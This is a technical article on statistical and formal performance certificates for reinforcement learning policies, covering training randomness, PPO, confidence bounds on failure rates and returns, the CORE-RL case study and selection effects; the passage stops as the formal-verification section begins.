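# Certifying the performance of reinforcement learning policies when training is random

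## What a performance certificate says and where training randomness enters

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour by trial and error. It acts in an environment, usually a simulator at first, and receives a numerical reward for what happens. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the program observes to an action. The policy is now usually a neural network, and engineers train such networks to fly drones, move robot arms and adjust the antennas of radio networks. A performance certificate is a statement, with a stated level of confidence, about how well a policy will do or how rarely it will fail. Certificates need careful reading because training is random. Running the same code twice ordinarily gives two different policies, and a statement that is true of one may be false of the other.

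### Markov decision processes, with and without constraints

The usual mathematical description of the environment is a Markov decision process. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition function, a reward function, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a time horizon $T$. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that, once these are given, earlier states and actions don't affect the probabilities. For a hovering drone, the state could be its position, velocity and orientation, the action a set of rotor thrusts, and the reward a measure of how close it stays to its target.

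A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions. One complete run of the policy, from a starting state to the end, is an episode (or rollout), and the sum of its rewards, often discounted, is the return. Two episodes of the same policy usually have different returns, since the start and the transitions are random and the actions may be too. The performance of the policy is therefore an expectation:

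$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

Except in toy problems nobody can compute this number exactly. Testers estimate it from episodes.

Reward alone is a poor way to express safety, because enough reward can make up for a collision. The constrained Markov decision process keeps the two apart. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, give the standard form: each step carries a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and the task is to maximize expected return while the expected total cost stays at or below a limit $b$:

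$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le b$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected return and $J_c$ is the same expectation with costs in place of rewards. The formal definition discounts future costs, but as Lim and Yoo point out, many tasks set the limit on the undiscounted sum over the episode, and the limit and the cost have to be on the same scale. For example, a robot that touches an obstacle at each of 1,000 steps, at a cost of 1 per step, has an undiscounted cost of 1,000 and a discounted cost of about 100 when $\gamma=0.99$, so a limit of 25 is far stricter when applied to the undiscounted cost.

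The constraint also applies to average cost. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that limiting an average is weaker than requiring safety at every time step, and different from bounding the probability of staying safe throughout. Suppose a policy incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 200 in the tenth. Its average cost is 20, so it meets a limit of 25, even though the cost of one episode in ten is eight times that limit.

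Someone who has to accept or reject a policy may care more about that tenth episode. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for testing policies whose inner workings the tester cannot see. It counts an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or if the episode's cost exceeds a budget. It uses both conditions because a policy that ended every episode immediately would be safe but useless.

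### PPO, step by step

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). As a policy gradient method, PPO repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights in the direction that seems to raise the expected return. Randomness enters before any learning happens, when the program draws the initial weights.

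Next, the current policy collects data in several copies of the environment. The copies run in parallel, each for a fixed number of steps, which may be far fewer than a full episode takes. In the robotics experiments of Schulman and colleagues, the network outputs the mean of a bell curve, and the program draws the action from that curve. These draws let the policy explore, and they are a second source of randomness. The environment's random starting states and transitions are a third.

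The algorithm then estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better things went than expected. What "expected" means comes from a learned value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return still to come from state $s$. The one-step surprise is

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

and the advantage estimate $\hat A_t$ adds up the surprises from step $t$ onward, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. This step rolls no new dice. It does inherit the luck of the sampled steps, plus the errors of a value function that is itself only partly trained.

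Now comes the update. Let $w_t(\theta)$ be the probability that the network with new weights $\theta$ gives to the action taken at step $t$, divided by the probability that the old network gave it. PPO maximizes

$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(w_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}\left(w_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon\right)\hat A_t\right)\right]$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is the average over the collected steps and "clip" cuts the ratio off at the two limits. Take $\epsilon=0.2$. If an action turned out well, the objective rewards making it more likely, but only up to 1.2 times its old probability. If it turned out badly, there is nothing to gain from pushing it below 0.8 times. The minimum makes the rule lopsided on purpose, so that a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. Without some such brake, updates can wreck the policy. On seven simulated robot tasks,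 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with $\epsilon=0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty at all. (A single task, in which a two-legged "half cheetah" has to run, was responsible for the negative sign.)

The program maximizes this objective by taking gradient steps on small random portions of the data, called minibatches, and passes over the whole batch several times. The order in which the data is shuffled into minibatches is a fourth source of randomness. The new policy then replaces the old one and collects fresh data, and the cycle repeats, often for millions of environment steps.

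The fifth source, the hardware, is the easiest to overlook. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. On a graphics processor (GPU), that order can change from one execution to the next. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this affects seven GPU robot simulators. In each simulator, a steel ball rolled down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes, with random seeds fixed and all deliberate variation switched off. Genesis and MJX gave the same result every time, to the precision reported. In Isaac Lab and ManiSkill, parallel copies of the scene diverged, but repeating the whole run gave the same overall set of outcomes. In MuJoCo Playground, MuJoCo Warp and Madrona, the overall set also changed from run to run. Zhang and colleagues used one machine and one contact-heavy scene, so the simulators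 may well behave differently on other machines or in other scenes.

### Why small differences grow

In reinforcement learning, a rounding error in the eighth decimal place often matters, because the training data are not fixed in advance. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) contrasts this with supervised learning, where the data set stays the same while the network changes. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine which states come up next, and so which examples the next update will use. A slightly different network eventually takes a different action, reaches different states, and learns from them, which makes its later actions differ even more.

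Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called this the cascading effect. They trained agents to play the Atari game Breakout with deep Q-learning, an older algorithm than PPO. With every source of randomness removed, five training runs produced identical networks. They then restored each source on its own, again with five runs. The standard deviation of the final scores was 7% of the mean for minibatch sampling, 12% for GPU arithmetic, 17% for exploratory actions, 38% for a random environment and 44% for the initial weights. In the GPU runs, rounding differences took tens of thousands of steps to change the agents' actions, and the runs diverged substantially only after that.

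The ranking of the sources is not very reliable, because five runs are few. When Nagarajan and colleagues scored each run by its best network instead of its last, the figure for minibatch sampling rose from 7% to 21%. Each source alone was still enough to produce different policies.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny perturbations reliably make otherwise identical neural network training runs diverge during an early chaotic phase, and that this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. However, later randomness still mattered in the reinforcement learning experiments on language models in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026). The researchers restored a run at step 150 with the same model, optimizer state and data order, and changed only the randomness of later rollouts. The resulting models still differed in how they reported their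 own failures. So fixing the initial weights, or even sharing the first part of training, doesn't guarantee the same behaviour at the end.

Some set-ups can remove the randomness altogether. In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) built a drone simulator that runs in lockstep with the learning program. Five PPO runs with the same seed produced networks with identical parameters, while five runs with different seeds produced five different policies. Exact repetition is very useful for finding bugs, but it reproduces the result of only one seed and gives no information about the policies that other seeds would produce.

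### The three parts of a certificate

A certificate for a policy needs a threshold, a bound on the chance of falling below it, and a confidence level. Schnitzer and colleagues write the three as $(B,\varepsilon,\delta)$. They apply them to a policy's expected return on a task it has not met before, but the same form works for single episodes in one environment. If $G$ is the return of a new episode, the certificate reads

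$$\Pr_{\text{test data}}\left[\ \Pr_{\text{episode}}(G<B)\le\varepsilon\ \right]\ge 1-\delta$$

The inner probability describes the policy. At most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its episodes have returns below $B$. The outer probability describes the testing procedure, which may by chance draw unrepresentative episodes. A procedure with confidence level $1-\delta=0.99$ yields a true bound in at least 99% of its uses. A safety certificate has the same form, with the failure of an episode in place of a low return.

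GS and colleagues distinguish the acceptable failure probability from the confidence level, two numbers that are easily confused. The acceptable failure probability, 0.05 in their example, is how much risk the user will accept. The confidence level is how sure the user wants to be that the true risk is that low. If a policy fails in three of 100 test episodes, the result does not certify a 5% limit even at 90% confidence, because a policy with a true failure rate of 6% would do as well or better in about one such test in seven. Calculating how many episodes would be enough requires the formulas for bounds from test episodes.

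The outer probability in the formula ranges only over test data, not over training. Schnitzer and colleagues take the policy as given and assume nothing about how it was trained, so their method works for any training algorithm, but the result applies only to the policy they tested.

### This policy, or the next one from the same code

Suppose a team trains a drone controller with PPO, runs the finished policy for 1,000 test episodes and counts 20 failures. This policy almost certainly fails in under 5% of episodes, as long as the episodes in use resemble those in the test. If the team then runs the same code with a new seed, the 1,000 episodes provide little evidence about whether the new policy will also fail in under 5% of episodes. They all came from one policy, so they amount to a single observation about the code.

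In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO repeatedly on one pendulum task with identical settings, and about 30% of the runs failed. Someone who trained once on that task and got a good policy could have certified it honestly without learning that about 30% of runs fail.

A policy-level certificate answers the question about the policy in hand. An algorithm-level guarantee is about the policies that a training procedure will produce, including those from runs that nobody has started yet. With $p(\pi)$ for the probability that an episode of policy $\pi$ fails, one version of the guarantee would be

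$$\Pr_{\text{training run}}\left[\,p(\pi)\le 0.05\,\right]\ge 0.9$$

so that at least nine runs in ten give an acceptable policy. A bound on the average failure rate over training runs is a weaker thing. If nine policies never fail and a tenth fails in 40% of its episodes, the average is 4%, and whoever receives the tenth policy will take no comfort from it.

More testing of each policy does little to help with the algorithm-level question. With $n$ training runs and $m$ test episodes for each, the variance of the overall average is

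$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{nm}$$

where the between-run variance is the spread of true performance across policies and the within-run variance is the spread across episodes of one policy. Only the second term shrinks with $m$. If both variances equal 1, then going from ten episodes to 100 for each of ten policies lowers the total from 0.11 to 0.101, which is a poor return on ten times the testing. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) contains this decomposition and an estimate from ten real runs with ten episodes each, and there too extra episodes promised only minor gains.

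The kind of statement someone needs depends on what they will do next. GS and colleagues consider a telecom operator that receives a control policy from a vendor as a sealed program or a remote service. The operator will deploy only that policy, with its weights frozen, so it doesn't matter to them how lucky the training run was. A policy-level certificate is the right kind for this operator, but it is no longer sufficient once the vendor ships a retrained version.

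A team that retrains regularly needs the algorithm-level guarantee. So does the reader of a paper that recommends an algorithm, because the reader will train a new policy rather than use the paper's. This need has been clear since at least 2017, when Henderson, Islam and colleagues split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*. The groups' averages differed enough to look like results from two different algorithms.

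Learning theory provides algorithm-level guarantees. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results of the form "with probability at least $1-\delta$, the algorithm outputs a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible". A certificate from test episodes uses the same letters with different meanings. In the results Steier surveys, $\delta$ covers the randomness of the learning process and $\varepsilon$ is a gap in performance, whereas in the certificate $\varepsilon$ is a chance of failure. These results also require assumptions about the environment and the class of functions, and Steier warns against applying theorems for linear models to arbitrary deep networks.

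### Two meanings of "seed"

A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A training seed sets the randomness of a training run, so changing it produces a new policy. An evaluation seed sets the randomness of the test episodes for a policy that is already trained. Researchers call both "the seed" and sometimes use one number for both. In *Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Actions* (2026), each seed controls the initial weights, the minibatches and the randomness of the evaluation. The spread of results over its five seeds therefore combines differences between training runs with randomness in the test episodes.

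Haridevan and colleagues isolated the randomness that comes from training. They varied the seed of the learning algorithm, held the environment's seed constant, and tested every policy on the same 20 episodes, so any difference in score had to come from training. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages the episodes within each of ten training runs and treats the ten runs as the independent units, so extra episodes or successive snapshots of one run do not increase the sample size.

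In a results table, "five seeds, 100 episodes each" can describe either five separately trained networks or one trained network evaluated under five seeds. The first gives five observations of the training algorithm. The second gives 500 episodes of a single policy, which may be enough to certify that policy but is only one observation of the algorithm for someone who plans to train their own.

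## Certificates from test episodes of one trained policy

The most direct way to certify a policy is to freeze the network's weights, run the policy for a number of episodes and record how each one ends. Because the weights are fixed, every episode is a draw from the same distribution, and standard formulas turn the results into a bound on the policy's performance. The tester doesn't need to see inside the network or have a mathematical model of the environment.

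In software verification, this method is called statistical model checking. In *PyDSMC*, Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues describe a Python tool that applies it to any environment with a Gymnasium interface, a widely used standard for connecting learning programs to simulators. The user names a property, such as the return or the probability of a collision, and sets either a number of episodes or a desired precision. The tool then chooses a statistical method, runs the episodes and reports a confidence interval.

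Returns logged during training are no substitute for test episodes. Gros and colleagues trained PPO on two tasks, a racetrack and a grid with obstacles, and ran separate test episodes throughout training. The logged returns mostly lay outside the confidence interval for the policy's real performance. During training, the policy takes exploratory actions and keeps changing while the returns being averaged are collected. The training curve also peaked at a different time from the tested performance, so an engineer who kept the network from the peak of the curve would have got a much worse policy than the best one available. Gros and colleagues did find tasks on which the two curves agreed, but they had to search for them.

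### Pass or fail: the Clopper-Pearson bound

Suppose a policy fails with unknown probability $p$, and the tester sees $k$ failures in $n$ independent episodes. The chance of seeing $k$ failures or fewer is

$$F(k;n,p)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

and it falls as $p$ rises. The method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 rejects every value of $p$ at which so good a result would have had a chance below $\delta$. The upper bound is the largest value that remains:

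$$\bar p=\max\{\,p : F(k;n,p)\ge\delta\,\}$$

Software computes the bound in one step, as the $1-\delta$ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k$. The drone controller in the earlier example failed in 20 of 1,000 episodes, so the bound at 95% confidence is about 2.9%.

This bound is wrong only if the tester rejects the true value of $p$. That happens only when the failure count is so low that $F$ falls below $\delta$, and the total probability of such counts is below $\delta$. The guarantee therefore holds for every $n$ and every $p$. Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2024), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, prove this for robot policies and note that no method can improve on the bound unless it adds its own random draw.

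The case without any failures is easy to work out by hand. $F(0;n,p)$ is just $(1-p)^n$, so the bound is $\bar p=1-\delta^{1/n}$, and certifying a failure rate below $p$ takes at least $\ln\delta/\ln(1-p)$ clean episodes. At 95% confidence that gives:

| Failure rate to certify | Clean episodes required |
|---|---|
| below 5% | 59 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of episodes needed is roughly three divided by the target failure rate. Running 2,995 episodes may take minutes in a fast simulator, but it takes about 50 hours on a real robot with one-minute episodes. If even one episode fails, the tester needs to run more.

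GS and colleagues calculated how many test episodes are needed to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence, depending on how many of the episodes fail. With no failures, the minimum is 45 episodes. With three failures it is 132, which is why the three failures in 100 episodes mentioned earlier were too many. With ten failures it is 306, and with 100 it is 2,275. In that last case the policy failed in only 4.4% of episodes, and most of the episodes are needed to distinguish that rate from 5%.

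Many programs use a simpler interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, which relies on the bell curve as an approximation. It breaks down when no episode fails, a case safety testing needs it to handle, because the estimated standard error is then zero and so is the width of the interval. The tool by Gros and colleagues uses the approximate methods by default. In their own results, it reported a collision probability between 0.0 and 0.0 for an agent that avoided moving obstacles in 1,000 episodes. The one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound for the same record is 0.3%.

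Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as promised, whatever the true value is. The bell-curve interval only does so on average over all possible values. If a policy fails in 1% of episodes, for example, a test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of containing no failures. The 95% bell-curve interval then contains only zero and misses the true failure rate. In the experiments of Gros and colleagues, sound Clopper-Pearson intervals needed about twice as many episodes as approximate ones.

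### Bounds on the average return

Returns are numbers on a scale, so the binomial formula no longer applies. Hoeffding's inequality is the simplest replacement. If the average return over $n$ independent episodes is $\bar G$, and every return must lie between $a$ and $b$, then with confidence $1-\delta$

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar G-(b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Halving the gap between the average and the bound takes four times as many episodes.

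The assumption that returns lie in a known range is awkward, but Vincent and colleagues explain that some limit on extreme values is unavoidable. Without one, a catastrophic return could be rare enough to be absent from the test episodes and bad enough to pull the true mean below any bound. If each reward lies between 0 and $r_{\max}$, the discounted return can't exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 times $r_{\max}$ when $\gamma=0.99$. If the rewards have no known limits, the tester can clip the scores to a chosen range, but the bound then applies to the clipped scores.

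Hoeffding's inequality makes no use of where the returns actually fell. Empirical Bernstein bounds do, through the sample variance $V$. A common version is

$$J(\pi)\ \ge\ \bar G-\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7(b-a)\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

The assumptions are the same, but the range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. The improvement is large when the returns cluster tightly inside a wide range.

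The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality (DKW) takes a different route and bounds the whole distribution of returns. Let $\hat F(x)$ be the fraction of test episodes with a return of at most $x$, and $F(x)$ the true probability. Then

$$\Pr\left[\sup_x\,\lvert\hat F(x)-F(x)\rvert>\Delta\right]\le\delta,\qquad \Delta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

so the true curve lies within a band of half-width $\Delta$ around the observed one, everywhere at once. To get a lower bound on the mean, the tester takes the worst distribution that fits in the band. In practice this means removing the best fraction $\Delta$ of the observed returns and putting the same share of probability on $a$, the lowest return possible. The inequality itself needs no range, but this last step does need the value of $a$.

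A policy for the Atari game Breakout shows how the methods differ. Gros and colleagues ran it for 10,000 episodes, which took more than ten hours. Its average score was 25.81, with a standard deviation of 15.41, and possible scores range from 0 to 864. They reported the DKW interval, and the other rows come from applying the formulas to the same figures. All the intervals are at 95% confidence, with the error split between the two sides.

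| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 14.08 | 37.54 | yes |
| Empirical Bernstein | 24.47 | 27.15 | yes |
| DKW | 24.84 | 37.54 | yes |
| Bell curve | 25.51 | 26.11 | no |

DKW gives the best guaranteed floor here because the observed scores are all near the bottom of the range, so moving 1.4% of them down to zero lowers the mean only slightly. Its ceiling is as poor as Hoeffding's, since 1.4% of the episodes could in principle have scored 864. A performance certificate needs only the floor. For a quantity to be minimized, the ceiling matters, and empirical Bernstein would be the better choice on data like these.

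### Quantiles and tail risk

A policy with a good average cost can still have a few terrible episodes, so Vincent and colleagues also bound two risk measures from finance. The value at risk at level $\tau$ is the $\tau$-quantile of the cost, meaning that a fraction $\tau$ of episodes have a cost at or below it. The conditional value at risk is the average cost over the worst fraction $1-\tau$ of episodes.

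The bound on a quantile needs no range at all. Sort the costs of $n$ episodes from lowest to highest. Each of them has a probability of at most $\tau$ of falling strictly below the true quantile, so the number that do is at most a binomial count. The tester finds the smallest position $k$ for which

$$F(k-1;n,\tau)\ge 1-\delta$$

and the $k$-th lowest cost is the upper bound. At 95% confidence, the highest cost in 59 episodes is an upper bound on the 95th percentile. This is the same 59 as in the table of clean episodes, because it is the same calculation: the chance that all 59 episodes fall below the true 95th percentile is at most $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5%.

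The conditional value at risk is harder to bound because it depends on how bad the worst episodes can get. Bounding it requires a known maximum cost and more data. At the same 95% level and 95% confidence, the bound of Vincent and colleagues is no better than that maximum with fewer than 600 episodes. They tested their bounds on three simulated robots by drawing 100 episodes 1,000 times, and each bound, set at 80% confidence, held in at least 80% of the draws. With 100 episodes, the bounds on quantiles and failure rates were close to the true values, but those on the mean and the conditional value at risk were rather loose.

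A single DKW band can bound the mean, every quantile and the tail average together. In *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) show that all these bounds hold whenever the true curve lies inside the band, so the tester need not divide $\delta$ among them. For a single quantile, however, the band gives a looser bound than the sorting method. With 1,000 episodes and 95% confidence, a one-sided band bounds the 95th percentile by the 989th lowest cost, whereas the sorting method can use about the 962nd.

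### Independent episodes, and when to stop

All these formulas assume that the episodes are independent. GS and colleagues reset the simulator to a newly drawn starting state and draw new noise for each episode. If a tester instead runs 10,000 episodes from the same 20 starting states, and neither the policy nor the simulator adds randomness, the test contains only 20 different episodes, and a formula with $n=10{,}000$ gives a far too tight bound.

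The formulas also assume that the tester fixed the number of episodes in advance. It is natural to run more episodes when a policy narrowly fails, but doing so makes a wrong pass more likely. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 5% at 95% confidence, and the policy's true rate is exactly 5%, so it should not pass. A test of 59 episodes with no failures allowed passes it 4.8% of the time. If the tester responds to a failed test by extending it to 93 episodes and allowing one failure, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 7.5%. Extending it again to 124 episodes and allowing two failures raises the chance to about 9.3%, almost twice the 5% error that 95% confidence allows.

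Budde and colleagues show that recomputing a Clopper-Pearson interval after every episode, and stopping once it is narrow enough, is unsound for this kind of reason. GS and colleagues suggest testing adaptively, running more episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. Giving up early on a hopeless policy is safe because it can only reduce the number of passes. Extending a test after a near miss is safe only if the tester has planned the extra checks and given each a share of $\delta$. The tester can also use part of $\delta$ for a rough first estimate, then use that estimate to set the size of the main test. Gros and colleagues include EBStop, a method based on a Bernstein bound, which may check after every episode because its guarantee already allows for the checking.

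### CORE-RL: twelve policies under test

The most complete recent application of these bounds is CORE-RL, which GS and colleagues published in October 2026. They trained policies on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of simulated robots with cost signals. A four-legged "ant" has to run without exceeding a speed limit, and a car and a simpler point-shaped robot have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The study used four algorithms: PPO, its predecessor TRPO (trust region policy optimization), and a "Lagrangian" version of each, which adds a self-adjusting penalty for cost.

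GS and colleagues trained each of the twelve policies for ten million steps, then froze it and ran 10,000 episodes in every test setting. An episode counted as a failure if the robot didn't complete the task or if its total cost exceeded 100. A policy passed if the Clopper-Pearson bound at 90% confidence on its failure rate was no higher than 5%.

The 90% applies to a group of settings together. GS and colleagues tested each policy under nine combinations of disturbances to its observations and actions, including one with no disturbances. If each of the nine bounds had a 10% chance of being wrong, at least one could easily be wrong. The Bonferroni correction limits each bound's chance of error to the permitted total divided by the number of bounds, here $0.1/9$, or about 1.1%. The chance that any of the nine is wrong is then at most 10%.

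Without disturbances, the observed failure rates were as follows, with the upper bounds in brackets:

| Algorithm | Ant | Car | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 99.1% (99.3%) | 19.5% (20.4%) | 10.6% (11.3%) |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 80.9% (81.8%) | 13.7% (14.5%) | 7.8% (8.4%) |
| TRPO | 99.9% (99.9%) | 19.7% (20.6%) | 12.3% (13.1%) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% (1.0%), **pass** | 4.6% (5.1%) | 2.9% (3.3%), **pass** |

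Only two of the twelve pass. This result depends a good deal on the combined definition of failure. The PPO car always completed its task but went over the cost budget in 19.5% of episodes. The PPO-Lagrangian car would have passed on cost alone, with a bound of 4.2%, but it failed the task in 10.1% of episodes. When GS and colleagues added noise to the observations of the ant trained with PPO, its cost violations fell from 97.5% of episodes to none, while its task failures rose from 16% to 86%. The violations presumably stopped because a robot that falls over early has little opportunity to exceed the speed limit.

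The TRPO-Lagrangian car narrowly missed certification. It failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes, under the 5% limit, but the data don't rule out a true rate as high as 5.1% at the required confidence. Without the Bonferroni correction, the bound would have been about 4.9% and the car would have passed. The same policy did pass when GS and colleagues added a little bell-shaped noise to its actions, with 4.4% observed failures and a bound of 4.9%. This doesn't show that the noise made the car safer, because the observed rate was 4.8% in another batch of 10,000 episodes under undisturbed conditions, and differences of this size can easily arise by chance. When the true rate is this close to the limit, whether a policy gets a certificate depends partly on chance, and failing to get one doesn't prove that the policy breaks the limit.

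The bound on the failure rate also depends on the cost budget. The Lagrangian algorithms trained with a limit of 25 on average cost, while the test allowed 100 in each episode. GS and colleagues varied the budget for the point robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, under small bounded disturbances. Averaged over the nine settings, the bound rose from 3.3% with a budget of 100 to 20% with a budget of 50 and 48% with a budget of 25.

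GS and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per task, with seed 0, so the results don't support ranking the algorithms, even though TRPO-Lagrangian has the best result on all three tasks. Each of the table's twelve results is about one trained policy, and two of them are certificates.

### Why the reward bounds came out so low

GS and colleagues also used Hoeffding's inequality to bound the expected return, but these bounds are much less useful. With slight noise on its actions, the PPO policy for the point robot had a mean return of 26.45, while the certified lower bound was −273.54.

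The formula makes it possible to work backwards to the cause. The gap between the mean and the bound is 299.99. With 10,000 episodes and an error of $0.1/9$ per setting, the square root in Hoeffding's inequality is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 90}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.0150$$

and dividing the gap by this number gives a range $b-a$ of 20,000. The calculation therefore allowed for returns spread over 20,000 points, on a task where the policies average about 27 at best. With that range it would take nine million episodes to bring the gap down to 10.

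The same gap of 300 matters little on the ant task, where the TRPO-Lagrangian policy averaged 2,863 and the bound was 2,563. The cost bounds are also informative. For the car, they lie 15 above the mean, which implies a range of 1,000, as would follow from a cost of at most 1 in each of 1,000 steps. The problem therefore comes from applying a generic range to a task with small returns, not from the inequality itself.

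A different bound would have helped even with the same range. If the point robot's returns had a standard deviation of 10, the empirical Bernstein gap would be about 25 instead of 300, and the lower bound would be just above zero. DKW would help less, because with a range from −10,000 to 10,000 it would still put 1.5% of the probability on a return of −10,000, and the lower bound would be around −124. Narrowing the range helps most. If returns were confined to a span of 100 points, the original Hoeffding gap would be 1.5.

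### When the environment changes

A certificate from test episodes applies only to the environment in which the policy was tested. GS and colleagues show how much more often a policy can fail when that environment changes. Their best policy, the ant trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, failed in 0.8% of undisturbed episodes, but in 92% when its observations had noise at 5% of their range. The car policy that narrowly missed its certificate failed in 4.6% of episodes with the usual arrangement of obstacles and in 19% after a change that GS and colleagues describe as mild. The same change raised the PPO car's failure rate from 20% to 91%.

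GS and colleagues respond by testing over a grid of disturbances and certifying only the part where the bound stays below 5%, which they call the operational design domain. For the TRPO-Lagrangian point robot, this domain includes moderate noise on the actions but only very small disturbances to the observations. Reporting the domain is more honest than reporting a single figure, although it still covers only the kinds of disturbance that the testers thought to include.

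If the failure rate in real use is known to exceed the simulated one by at most $\alpha$, Vincent and colleagues restore the guarantee by adding $\alpha$ to the Clopper-Pearson bound. But $\alpha$ is hard to know, and has to come from past experience or from trials on the real system. For the car in its new surroundings, $\alpha$ would have to be at least 14 percentage points, nearly three times the bound it is meant to correct. Schnitzer and colleagues note that bounds of this kind account only for the randomness of episodes within one fixed task, so a guarantee for new tasks drawn at random needs a further statistical step.

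### Picking the best of several policies

Teams often train several policies and deploy the best. If they use the same test episodes to choose the policy and to certify it, the certificate is invalid.

Imagine 20 policies that all fail in exactly 10% of episodes. The team tests each for 30 episodes and looks for one with a clean record. By the zero-failure formula, 30 clean episodes certify a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence. For any one of these policies that certificate would be false, and the chance of obtaining it is $0.9^{30}$, about 4%, as the confidence level promises. But the team has 20 chances. The probability that at least one policy has a clean record is

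$$1-(1-0.9^{30})^{20}\approx 0.58$$

so more often than not the team finds a policy that seems to qualify, and the certificate is wrong every time. Nobody has cheated or made an arithmetical error. The team has simply picked the luckiest test and treated it as a typical one.

The easiest remedy is to test the chosen policy on fresh episodes and base the certificate on those alone. The first 600 episodes are then used only to choose the policy. The chosen policy gets 30 new episodes, and its chance of a wrong pass is back to 4%. If it fails the second test, the team can't keep testing runners-up until one passes, because each extra test adds another chance of a wrong pass.

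The other remedy is to keep the data and demand more of each bound. Vincent and colleagues prove that if each of $m$ bounds holds with confidence $1-\delta$, the bound of the selected policy may hold with a probability as low as $(1-\delta)^m$. The worst case occurs when all the policies are equally good, as in the example. To be safe, each bound should have an error of only

$$\bar\delta=1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}$$

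which statisticians know as the Šidák correction. With 20 policies and $\delta=0.05$ it comes to 0.26%. Thirty clean episodes then certify only a failure rate below 18%, and a bound of 9.5% takes 60 clean episodes per policy. That makes 1,200 episodes in total, against 630 with a fresh test of the winner. If all the policies face the same randomly drawn episodes, their results are no longer independent and the team should use Bonferroni's $\delta/m$ instead, which is slightly stricter.

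Vincent and colleagues tested the effect with a simulated robot hand that had to turn over an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They prepared 20 fixed sequences of movements, ran each 30 times, and selected the one with the lowest bound on the 70th percentile of its cost. They repeated this selection 500 times. The corrected bounds held at least 80% of the time, as intended, but the uncorrected ones did not. The movements were planned rather than produced by trained networks, but the mathematics does not depend on where a policy comes from.

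The same issue affects anyone who picks a policy from the table in CORE-RL, because GS and colleagues corrected for the nine settings of each policy but not for the twelve policies. It makes no difference in this case, because dividing the error by 108 instead of 9 would give bounds of about 1.1% and 3.4% for the two successful policies, still under the limit.

If the candidates come from repeated runs of the same code, a team that plans to retrain should also keep the test records of the policies it rejects, because the next run will draw a policy from the same distribution that produced all the candidates.

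## Formal verification of trained policy networks

Formal verification analyses the trained network itself, whereas even 10,000 test episodes cover only the situations that arise in them. The network is a fixed mathematical function, so software can sometimes prove a statement about its output for every input in a chosen set, including inputs that no test would reach. Such a proof has no confidence level because it doesn't depend on a random sample. It is still a policy-level certificate, and it covers only the inputs and behaviour specified in the query.

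### What goes into a query

A query consists of the trained network $f$, a set $\mathcal X$ of inputs and a set $\mathcal Y$ of forbidden outputs. The verifier has to determine whether

$$\exists\,x\in\mathcal X:\ f(x)\in\mathcal Y$$

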